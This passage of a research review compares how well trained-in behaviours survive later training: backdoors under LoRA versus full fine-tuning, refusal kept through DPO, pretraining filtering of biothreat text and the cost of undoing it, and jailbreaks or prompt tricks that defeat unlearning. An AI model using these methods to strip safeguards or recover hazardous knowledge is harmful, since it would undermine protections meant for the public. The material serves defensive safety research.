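Each of the new terms contains either the old A, which determines what the adapter responds to, or the old B, which determines where its output goes. Later training of the same adapter can therefore act only through the few directions that carry the planted behaviour. A new adapter starts with B at zero and A at random values, so its first training steps mostly use other directions and leave the original change in place. This explanation follows from the algebra, but neither study tested it.

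The same reasoning may explain why the later training method matters when the backdoor is already part of the main weights. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), clean training with a LoRA often leaves such a backdoor working, while full fine-tuning overwrites more of it. In the replication, full fine-tuning also did better than a LoRA against the most persistent 8B backdoor, but not well enough. At the highest rate the researchers tried, pirate training with full fine-tuning halved the planted response but lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

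Some evidence suggests why low-rank installations might be fragile. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, decomposed weight matrices into directions ranked by strength. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing directions, while LoRA added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. In Llama 2 7B these appeared at ranks up to at least 256 but were absent at rank 2,048 in a model trained on mathematics, much as the durability gap narrowed with rank. When the researchers trained models on a series of tasks, the LoRA versions tended to forget the earlier tasks more. However, each model was trained with the same method at every stage, so this test can't show whether the forgetting comes from how a skill was installed or from how the next one was.

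*Representational Inertia* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA in a controlled experiment that matches the models' behaviour, as such comparisons require. It trained two base models to refuse harmful requests, using the same data for both methods, and every resulting model refused 99 to 100% of a standard set. It then intervened on the activations at each layer in turn to see where refusal could be reversed. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, reversal worked 10 to 19 layers later after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. In Qwen2.5-7B, it never worked after full fine-tuning, but it worked at layer 26 of 28 in three of five rank-8 LoRA runs.

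The two methods therefore produced the same refusals through different changes inside the model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues found in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that the planting method also strongly affects how easily interpretability tools detect a planted behaviour. But the refusal experiment involved no later training, so it can't show whether the deeper change is also more durable. Fine-tuning those models on ordinary data would test this directly, with the starting behaviour already matched. The test would be worth running at several learning rates, using a new adapter in some runs and full fine-tuning in others.

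The source of the answers used in later training is a less likely explanation for why planted behaviours fade. A commenter on the hidden-instruction study suggested that the false belief weakened partly because Alpaca's answers are unlike what the model would write itself, so learning them forces large changes. The commenter added that training on the model's own answers might do less harm. De la Fuente and Conmy's later training used the model's own answers, yet an earlier model with the same philosophy training still lost 88% of the installed change at its worst point, compared with 39% for a version that had also been through midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and the training that makes a model an assistant.

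## Behaviours prepared or prevented during pretraining

The midtrained model differed from the other one before either had learned the philosophy from example answers. Choices during pretraining can prepare a model to keep a behaviour it learns later. Developers can also prevent a model from acquiring some knowledge by leaving the relevant text out of the pretraining data.

### The last text before post-training

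Lu and colleagues ran the most direct test of preparation, because their six copies of a model were nearly matched when the later training began. The copies branched from OLMo-2-1B, an open model, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each copy then trained on its own final 500 million tokens, about 1% of the total. Two copies ended on web text, selected in different ways. The other four ended on mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI systems ought to behave, and safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and then criticised or revised them.

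Every copy then went through SFT on the same 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and DPO on the same 60,000 answer pairs, which rewarded helpfulness. After SFT, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy refused 88.2%. The table shows how many percentage points of refusal each copy lost during DPO, averaged over three seeds. The last column is for a copy that skipped the final window.

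| Test set | Web text | Safety text | No final window |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 21.6 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 36.7 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 | 55.0 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 37.8 |

The safety-text copy began slightly behind, so a head start can't explain its smaller loss. Nor can a smaller change from DPO, since the weights of both copies moved by almost exactly the same amount in the one pair that the researchers checked.

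The protection depended on the content of the window. The second kind of web text and the mathematical text gave none, while the synthetic educational text gave some, mostly on XSTest. The writing about how AI ought to behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but had no consistent effect, so practice with the wording of refusals probably doesn't explain the protection. Lu and colleagues suspect that refusal is harder to erode when it rests on reasoning about harm, but they haven't tested this.

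Timing also mattered. The researchers trained two more copies on both safety text and web text, in opposite orders. When the safety text came last, DPO lowered refusal by 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest. When it came first, refusal fell by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, about as much as it would in a model with no safety text. So 500 million tokens of web text were enough to undo the preparation.

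The safety-text copy also kept more of its refusal than the web-text copy after training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The researchers used GRPO to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both ended up correct about 59% of the time, but the web-text copy's refusal rate fell 16.9 points and the safety-text copy's only 6.1. On a second arithmetic task, the drops were 18.2 and 10.5 points. In Pythia-1B, a model from another family, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 25.3 points in the web-text version and 10.5 in the safety-text version. That pair is less well matched, because the safety-text version refused 79.6% of requests before DPO and the web-text version 84.3%.

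The effect was weaker when the window was a smaller share of pretraining. On the full test sets, which included some prompts that overlapped with the safety text, the gap between the copies was 9.1 points when they branched at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points at 504 billion, with wide variation between seeds, and about 0.5 points at 4 trillion. Shrinking the window also weakened the effect. At 49 billion tokens, a window of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none. If the effect depends on this share, a developer who pretrains on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to reach 1% of pretraining.

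The protection also had drawbacks. After DPO, the safety-text copy refused more borderline but harmless requests, and it scored 0.9 points lower on four tests of general ability. A classifier that scored the answers for harmfulness found at most a weak difference between the copies. The lasting effect was therefore a broad tendency to refuse. The safety-text copy might already have had a stronger tendency to refuse after SFT, but refusal rates close to 90% in both copies could have hidden the difference. Measuring how likely each copy was to refuse each prompt before DPO would show whether they already differed.

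### Seeing the post-training data early

Feng and colleagues prepared their models more directly, by mixing some of the post-training data into pretraining. In the main experiments, they trained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on texts about music, and then on texts about chemistry. They continued the music stage until the loss stopped improving, so models with and without early exposure looked equal at the end of it, and the advantage of early exposure appeared only in the chemistry stage.

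The benefit also appeared when the models learned to follow instructions instead of learning about music, with one exception. At a billion parameters, early exposure to FLAN, an older instruction dataset, did not noticeably improve the trade-off between remembering the instructions and learning the next task, though a newer instruction dataset did. Among the smaller models, those post-trained by full fine-tuning generally had a better trade-off than those trained with LoRA adapters.

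Feng and colleagues explain the benefit by analysing a two-layer linear network. Each feature's strength is the product of two weights, as in the two-weight model described earlier, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other. If both weights are zero, training can't change either. Suppose some features are useful only for music. Pretraining without music leaves them at zero, so post-training can't use them and has to alter features that are also used for general text. Chemistry training then overwrites those shared features.

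Suppose that a fraction α of the pretraining data is about music and a music feature has strength β in that data. Its effective strength during pretraining is αβ, and the network learns it if αβ is large enough compared with the strengths of other features. Post-training can then build on the music feature. Chemistry texts don't activate this feature, so its gradient is zero during the chemistry stage and what it stores doesn't change. In a real language model, no feature has an activation of exactly zero, so the theorem describes a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that language models work this way.

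A check on a larger model fits the explanation. The researchers fine-tuned the instruction-trained version of OLMo-2-7B on chemistry, then measured how much worse it had become at predicting 50,000 of its own SFT examples. It forgot less on familiar examples, meaning those the base model already predicted well. Even among examples that the model predicted equally well after SFT, it forgot about a quarter as much on the familiar ones as on the unfamiliar ones. Familiar examples may differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments that controlled exposure.

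### Midtraining before and without alignment training

De la Fuente and Conmy compared two versions of Qwen3-32B released by another group. Both had learned the philosophy of impermanence from example answers, but one had first been midtrained on synthetic documents.

The SFT-only model later lost 88% of the change and the midtrained model lost 39%. This gap is large, but each figure comes from a single seed and the models weren't matched. In a separate evaluation before the later training, the SFT-only model misbehaved in 12.3% of the simulated scenarios and the midtrained model in 4.3%. The midtrained model no longer leaked data, but it let someone die more often, in 8.7% of cases against 4.7%. It had also received more training in total. Either the stronger starting behaviour or the extra training might explain its durability, and testing a version given an equal amount of additional SFT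 would help to separate these from the effect of midtraining.

Timing also mattered within the fine-tuning stage. When the researchers mixed 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to ordinary prompts into the philosophy training from the start, the model misbehaved in 4.0% of cases and recovered most of the scientific ability it had lost through the philosophy training. In an earlier run, where they trained on ordinary answers only after the philosophy training, the model's ability also recovered, but misbehaviour rose to 41%, about the original level. The two runs didn't share a checkpoint, so the exact difference is uncertain, but data that erases a behaviour when added afterwards can apparently leave it intact when mixed in from the start.

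In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers tested midtraining on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and found much weaker effects. They trained one copy on 230,000 synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems choose an aligned action. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the systems choose a misaligned action, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training, by SFT and by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

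On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copy midtrained on aligned documents scored best of the three and the copy midtrained on misaligned ones scored worst, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook. In most tests based on conversations, the two midtrained copies scored about the same, and at least as well as the copy without midtraining. On agentic tasks, where the model acts as well as answers, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. In both the conversations and the agentic tasks, further reinforcement learning affected the scores more than midtraining had.

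The OpenAI study may disagree with the other two because it tested something different. It deliberately left out safety training, so there was no later alignment behaviour for midtraining to protect. Lu and colleagues' safety text didn't raise refusal after SFT either, and its only benefit was that more refusal survived DPO. The OpenAI result is good evidence that this kind of midtraining doesn't install broad good behaviour by itself, but it is little evidence about whether midtraining would help a model keep behaviour that it learned afterwards. Giving all three copies the same safety training before the reinforcement learning would test that.

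The amount of data may also matter. Developers usually train models of this kind on trillions of tokens, so 340 million tokens is probably less than 0.1% of pretraining. The effect that Lu and colleagues found had also almost disappeared at such small shares.

### Never learning something and suppressing it

Leaving text out of pretraining is the large-scale counterpart of training an oracle model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated subjects.

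The study compared filtering with circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, which trains an ordinary model so that harmful text produces scrambled activations. Before any attack, the two safeguards were about equally effective. Circuit breaking lowered scores more on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, but filtering lowered them more, to chance, when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

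After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology, the circuit-broken models soon recovered their knowledge of the subject, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles didn't contain the relevant facts, so whatever the circuit-broken models regained must still have been in their weights. Unrelated training can therefore restore suppressed knowledge by accident, whereas a model that never learned the facts has to be given them.

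Filtered models did learn the missing information through fine-tuning, but slowly. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on papers about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the filtered ones resisted more than ten times as long as those with safeguards added after pretraining. An attacker with the right documents can still supply the missing information, so Casper overstated the result when he said in a University of Oxford announcement that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts."

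### How much filtering costs to undo

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing power. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to obtain. The benchmark and documents they used cost another group more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble.

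Maiwald and colleagues ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Both this gap and the cost of closing it grew with model size. The smallest models had recovered by the first measurement, while the largest needed between $47 and $79 of computation. The attacker's data problem is smaller here, provided the excluded sequences are publicly available.

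Filtering whole documents also loses good text, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). Filtering individual tokens is more precise. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared both kinds of filtering with a method that also uses the removed documents. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on the removed medical text. They also compared this method with RMU, the unlearning method that misdirects activations, applied to a filtered model after pretraining.

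The table shows how many million tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model. The last two columns show how much each method had raised the loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions before that fine-tuning.

| Method | Tokens, 113M model | Tokens, 1B model | Medical loss, 1B | Biology loss, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 | +1.27 | +0.44 |
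| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 | +3.04 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 | +4.69 | +1.13 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 0.39 | 2.09 | +4.09 | +0.59 |

Among the larger models, RMU applied after pretraining damaged medical answers slightly more than gradient ascent during pretraining did, but undoing the damage took about a fourteenth as much fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that timing affects durability. However, the two methods also have different objectives, so a cleaner comparison would apply the same gradient ascent after pretraining.

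The model trained with gradient ascent also relearned far more slowly than the one that had only missed the medical documents. Missing those documents can't explain the difference, since both models had missed them. Gradient ascent must have made medical text harder to learn, and the small effect on biology suggests this was fairly specific to medicine.

These amounts are all tiny, and even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the larger model's pretraining data. They are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the target was loss on medical papers, not answers to questions. A model can lower its loss by picking up the papers' style, but it needs facts to answer questions. On medical questions, gradient ascent no longer had an advantage over token filtering by the end of Glarou and Jaggi's longest attacks.

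### Does the scale of the weights explain the resistance?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) raises a more fundamental challenge. It applies the reasoning behind the two-weight example to the *Deep Ignorance* models. In a transformer, how much each token attends to the others depends on the products of two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying the query weights by α and dividing the key weights by α leaves these products, and therefore the model's outputs, unchanged, but it changes the gradients. The table shows the results of rescaling the models this way and fine-tuning them on questions about hazardous biology for 293 steps, with three seeds.

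| Model | α | Median steps to first reach 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one, and it made the unfiltered model learn them more slowly than the filtered one had before. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent benefit of filtering is an artefact of how the weights were scaled.

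The table doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Accuracy on the training questions can rise through memorisation, and on the other questions the rescaled filtered model still finished six points behind the unfiltered one, although results varied nearly as much between seeds. The test was also much shorter than the original 10,000 steps and used plain gradient descent. A determined attacker would pick the fastest scaling for each model, so slowing down the unfiltered model shows only that its relearning speed can change. The experiment does show that a gap in relearning speed is poor evidence of how much knowledge a model contains unless the tester has tried several scalings.

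This objection doesn't apply to the Wikipedia result, because a filtered model can't learn facts from articles that don't contain them, no matter how its weights are scaled.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing information does not guarantee slow relearning. In one construction, the last layer gives the same output for every input, so the output contains no information about the right answer. The earlier layers still compute everything needed, and a single training step restores the answers. Filtering has a milder version of this problem, because a model trained without the forbidden documents may still learn their contents quickly if its training covered enough related science.

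### What filtering cannot prevent

Keeping a fact out of the weights doesn't stop a model from using it when someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, but the circuit-broken ones did not. Combining the two safeguards gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

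The developer may also want some users to have the knowledge, and filtering removes it for everyone. Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative, which confines the knowledge to a small set of weights during training and deletes those weights before release. The developer can then keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the reduced one. Unlike subtracting a separately trained task vector, this deletion isn't guaranteed to be exact, because the remaining weights were trained alongside the deleted ones and may contain some of the same knowledge.

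Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that a filter can catch the small number of documents that contain precise facts, but that a tendency can emerge without such documents because it needs no precise knowledge. Some exposure to bad behaviour may also help a model learn to avoid it. In one of OpenAI's conversation tests, the copy trained on stories of misaligned AI behaved better than the copy trained on stories of aligned AI, possibly because the stories of misaligned AI made such failures easier to recognise during later training.

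## Resistance to adversarial prompts

Anyone who can message a model can try an adversarial prompt, whereas fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights or to a training service. Prompting is also a different kind of test from further training because it doesn't change the weights. In the two-weight example, no prompt could distinguish models A and B, but a single training step could.

If two models seemed matched on ordinary tests but differ in their resistance to adversarial prompts, the tests must have missed some inputs on which their outputs differ. Training methods can produce such hidden differences because each method trains a model on different examples, and attackers look for inputs unlike those examples.

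White-box attacks use the model's weights to guide the search for a prompt, while black-box attacks use only its answers. A model can resist both by refusing everything, so a useful comparison also counts refusals of harmless requests.

### Training objectives compared on the same prompts

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They first trained it briefly with SFT on examples that reason about harmful requests before answering. They then continued training with each of the three methods, using the same prompts and about the same amount of computation. They also trained a version using reinforcement learning without any reasoning.

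For each method, they trained five models, varying the share of harmful requests in the prompts from 10% to 90%. They measured how often each model withstood four attacks, two white-box and two black-box, and how often it answered harmless requests that look suspicious. This gives each method a curve instead of a single score, so the methods' resistance can be compared at equal rates of needless refusal.

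Reinforcement learning with reasoning had the best curve. Even without reasoning, reinforcement learning did better than SFT with reasoning. Training on a larger share of harmful prompts made the reinforcement learning models more resistant but also more prone to needless refusals. It made little difference to the SFT and DPO models, and other training settings didn't help them.

SFT with reasoning was safer than reinforcement learning without it against one of the white-box attacks but less safe against one of the black-box attacks, a difference that the average over the four attacks doesn't show. Kim and colleagues had aimed the white-box attack at the reasoning, and some models wrote a harmful answer in their reasoning and then a safe final answer. The scoring counted only the final answer, so part of the benefit of reasoning depends on the user not being able to read it.

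The two methods that used reasoning differed more under the black-box attack than under the white-box attack. When the reasoning ended properly, the model trained by reinforcement learning withstood the black-box attack 94.5% of the time and the SFT model 73.0%. Under the white-box attack, they did so 92.8% and 82.7% of the time. However, the white-box attack disrupted the format of the reasoning in 31% of the reinforcement learning model's responses and 8% of the SFT model's.

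Kim and colleagues also compared their models with representation rerouting, a published defence that they retrained on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B after removing the test questions from its training data. The rerouted Llama had a slightly worse trade-off than their much smaller model. The rerouted Mistral often replied to harmless requests with gibberish, which counted as refusal. Because the base models and training data differed, this compares the finished defences more than the methods.

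The main comparison also doesn't isolate the training objective, because the SFT model imitated fixed answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, while reinforcement learning used answers the model had just written. That difference explained why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, and it might matter here too. A good test would be to run SFT on the model's own safest answers.

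DPO's weak result may also be specific to this experiment. In *Safety Instincts* (2025), DPO versions of four models withstood 96.0% to 98.2% of attempts, averaged over 20 kinds of attack. Another method could do only slightly better, although defence rates alone don't show how many harmless requests the models refused.

### How much depends on the data

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared the same three families of method in reasoning models. The preference method, contrastive pivot optimisation, learns from pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning. The table gives safety scores (higher is safer) on two benchmarks. AttaQ contains adversarial questions about several kinds of harm, and AIR-Bench measures how often the model refuses requests that regulations or company policies treat as risky. R1-Distill is a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

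| Training and data | R1-Distill, AttaQ | R1-Distill, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT, R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Preference optimisation, R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

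Reinforcement learning scored highest throughout, and Jia and colleagues conclude that it is the better way to make reasoning models safe. It also damaged some reasoning skills less than SFT did. But it scored only 0.02 to 0.07 higher than SFT on the same prompts, and preference optimisation scored 0 to 0.12 higher than SFT on the same dataset. Changing the dataset while keeping SFT made a larger difference, moving scores by 0.22 to 0.39. Some of that difference may come from training length, since the STAR-1 runs made five passes through the data and the others only one.

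The match between data and model also matters. SFT on STAR-1, whose answers came from DeepSeek-R1, raised R1-Distill's AttaQ score by 0.39. It raised the score of Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model with a different architecture and pretraining, by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score, but R1-Distill overtook it. Jia and colleagues found that R1-Distill already gave the STAR-1 text higher probabilities than Granite did, which fits their explanation that SFT works best on text resembling the model's own.

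These benchmarks are a weaker test than Kim and colleagues' because no attacker adapted the questions to the model, which Jia and colleagues list as a limitation. A model could also raise its AIR-Bench score by refusing more of everything. The results therefore support a small safety advantage for reinforcement learning on difficult questions, but provide little evidence about resistance to determined attackers.

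What SFT examples teach a model to do can also affect its resistance to attacks, and can evidently matter more than the number of examples. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained a model to draft an answer and check it before replying. Trained on 63,000 examples, this model resisted several kinds of jailbreak better than one trained by ordinary SFT on 262,000 examples from similar sources.

### Would the ranking hold on another base model?

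*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measures how much resistance varies when the method stays the same. The researchers started with 75 base models of a billion parameters each, which came from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave every model the same safety training, SFT followed by DPO, and then repeated it with the examples in a different order.

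The researchers recorded how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, then correlated these rates between pairs of models. After correcting for sampling noise, the average correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models with different pretraining data. The most successful of 91 types of attack was the same in 67% of pairs from one pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

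Kim and colleagues therefore removed a large source of variation by comparing methods on one base model, though their results may hold only for that model. The jailbreak study didn't vary the training method, so it can't show how often a ranking of methods would change from one base model to another. But when one type of attack led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 25% of the time on a model from a different pretraining run and 2% of the time on a model from the same run. Small gaps between training methods deserve similar caution until someone repeats the comparison on several base models.

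### Trained character, steering and system prompts

A developer can give a model a personality by training it, steering its activations while it runs, or describing the personality in a system prompt. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared all three methods in *Open Character Training*. They tested 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving and malicious, on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with four to eight billion parameters. To train each persona, they first used DPO to make the model favour answers that a larger model had written in character over the original model's ordinary answers. They then used SFT on the trained model's reflections about its character and its conversations with itself.

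One study tested how well personas lasted by adding instructions to stop role-playing, in eight variations, and checking whether a classifier could still identify the persona from the answer. Personas from system prompts were especially fragile, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Training had the best average result across the three models.

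System prompts may be fragile because the persona and the attack are both instructions, so a model that follows instructions well can drop the persona as readily as it adopted it. Steering and training don't depend on an instruction that a later one can override, but Maiya and colleagues found that steering often made answers exaggerated or incoherent. A judge model preferred the trained models' answers to the steered ones for coherence in 78% to 94% of comparisons. Exaggeration might also have helped steering in the first test, since an exaggerated persona is easier for a classifier to recognise.

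Adding the SFT stage made the models more resistant than DPO alone did. In another test, the trained model had to continue a conversation that began with an ordinary answer from the original model. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after both stages for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. The two-stage models had more training in total, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the reflective data.

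The contrast between training and steering is sharper for safety. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared DPO with three kinds of steering, using the same safety data for each, on three instruction-tuned models. On average, a role-play jailbreak succeeded 41.1% of the time on the original models and 2.7% after DPO. Two standard kinds of steering lowered the rate by less than half a percentage point. Flow-based steering, which is more elaborate, lowered it to 30.8%. DPO and flow-based steering both increased needless refusals, from 20.5% to about 28%.

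Flow-based steering sometimes matched or beat DPO when the researchers had only a small amount of carefully filtered data, though they tested this fully on only one model. More data consistently helped DPO but did little for the two simpler kinds of steering. The ranking of these methods may therefore depend on how much safety data a developer has.

### Unlearned models under changed prompts

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods across three model families. They rephrased or translated multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, or added irrelevant text to them. The clearest contrast was between RMU and erasure of language memory (ELM), which trains the model to imitate someone who lacks the knowledge.

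RMU and ELM had each lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 66.5% to about 30% on the original questions. The RMU model's accuracy stayed between 26% and 34% under the changed prompts. Most changes had only a modest effect on the ELM model as well, but one kind of irrelevant text raised its accuracy to 57.3%, restoring about three quarters of the accuracy lost to unlearning. The same kind of text raised the accuracy of ELM versions of four base models from between 29% and 34% to between 47% and 59%.

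The two models had also reached their matching scores in different ways. The ELM model chose one of the four options about 90% of the time and was usually wrong. The RMU model chose an option only about 40% of the time and otherwise gave no valid answer. When it chose one, it was right about 40% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. This could mean that it kept some of the knowledge, or that it answered normally mainly on the easier questions.

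The researchers also trained probes to read the correct answer from each model's activations. The probes failed on the RMU model, with or without the added text. In the ELM model, the added text made the answer readable in the activations as well as in the output. A plausible explanation is that ELM teaches a model to act ignorant when it recognises the topic, and unusual text makes the topic harder to recognise. RMU disrupts the processing of the question itself, so changing the prompt is less likely to recover the answer.

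Of the other methods, representation rerouting and PB&J (which projects information out of the activations) resisted the changed prompts without much loss of general ability. GradDiff, RepNoise, TAR and a version of RMU with adversarial training also resisted the prompts, but the models trained with them lost more general ability, which may explain part of their resistance.

### Does resistance to prompts predict resistance to fine-tuning?

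Fine-tuning shows that RMU does not remove knowledge robustly, although Jang and colleagues describe it that way. Several of the models they tested came from a collection released by Che and colleagues, who had attacked the models with both prompts and tampering, which means changing activations or weights. PB&J resisted prompts better than RMU did, but it was less resistant to tampering. The best prompt attack raised accuracy on hazardous biology from 26% to 34% for RMU and from 31% to 32% for PB&J. The best tampering attack raised it to 57% for RMU and 64% for PB&J.

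Across all 65 unlearned models, some kinds of tampering predicted the success of prompt attacks better than others. Models vulnerable to one prompt attack tended to be vulnerable to the others, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. The success of harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text, deleting the least important weights, or perturbing the activations also predicted the success of prompt attacks fairly well. Fine-tuning on biology papers was the least like the other attacks. Harmless fine-tuning and prompts may both succeed when the suppression is shallow enough for almost any disturbance to break it, while targeted training can also rebuild connections that a disturbance would leave broken.

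These correlations probably overstate how well one test predicts another. All but one of the 65 models came from just eight unlearning runs, with eight checkpoints saved from each, so they are far from independent. Che and colleagues also measured an attack's success by how much it raised the score, and a model early in its unlearning run has little to regain under any attack. That alone would make the results of different attacks correlate, although they reduced the problem by giving more weight to models with better unlearning.

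In a separate test of nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, resistance to prompt attacks did not reliably correlate with resistance to tampering, though nine models are too few to rule out a correlation. Resistance to tampering did correlate well with resistance to a commercial attack that unfolds over several messages.

A more dependable finding is that fine-tuning usually recovers at least as much removed knowledge as prompts do. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 unlearned models. It also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the researchers couldn't see beforehand. A model that withstands strong fine-tuning will therefore probably withstand prompts that try to recover the same knowledge, but withstanding prompts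 is much weaker evidence that a model will withstand fine-tuning.

Guan and colleagues repeated their jailbreaks after harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca. The role-play attack's success rate rose from 2.7% to 43.6% on the DPO models, the largest increase for any method. But it also rose from 41.1% to 73.5% on the original models, so fine-tuning weakened safety even without DPO. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each treated version and the original model after the same fine-tuning.

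| Method and attack | Fewer successes before fine-tuning | Fewer successes after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, role-play | 38.4 | 29.9 |
| DPO, refusal suppression | 27.1 | 24.5 |
| Flow-based steering, role-play | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| Flow-based steering, refusal suppression | 9.0 | 3.6 |

Measured in percentage points, most of the protection that DPO added survived harmless fine-tuning. The proportional drop was larger. Before fine-tuning, DPO prevented 93% of the role-play attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and afterwards it prevented 41%. The DPO models resisted adversarial prompts best of those tested both before and after fine-tuning, even though attack success rates against them changed the most. The experiment covered three base models and fixed attacks, and didn't include malicious fine-tuning. Some results came from a single training run.

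### Passing one test and failing the other

A two-weight model can show how one training step restores knowledge that no prompt could elicit. Suppose the output is again w₂w₁x, with w₁ at 10 and w₂ at 0. The output is 0 for every input, so no prompt can change it. If we then train the model for one step on the input 1 with the target 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, the gradient for w₂ is −10. This moves w₂ to 0.1, and the output for that input becomes exactly 1.

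If w₁ had been 1 instead of 10, the model would have passed the same prompt tests, but its output after that step would have been only 0.01. The large w₁ represents stored knowledge, and the zero w₂ represents the broken connection. Prompt tests can't distinguish the two models because they never change w₂.

A prompt can defeat data filtering by supplying the knowledge that the weights lack, as happened when O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the relevant abstracts. A prompt can also get past refusal in a model that already has the knowledge. A defence that makes refusal hard to train away may still leave some unusual requests that the model never learned to refuse, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

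## What inside a model predicts whether a behaviour will last

Anyone with a model's weights can examine its internals as well as its outputs. Researchers have proposed several internal measures that might show how durable a behaviour is, each based on an explanation of why some behaviours last and others don't.

### How far the weights moved

Unlearning that moves the weights only a short way leaves the original model close by, and a little further training might lead back to it. The usual measure is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights:

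distance = ‖θ_unlearned − θ_original‖

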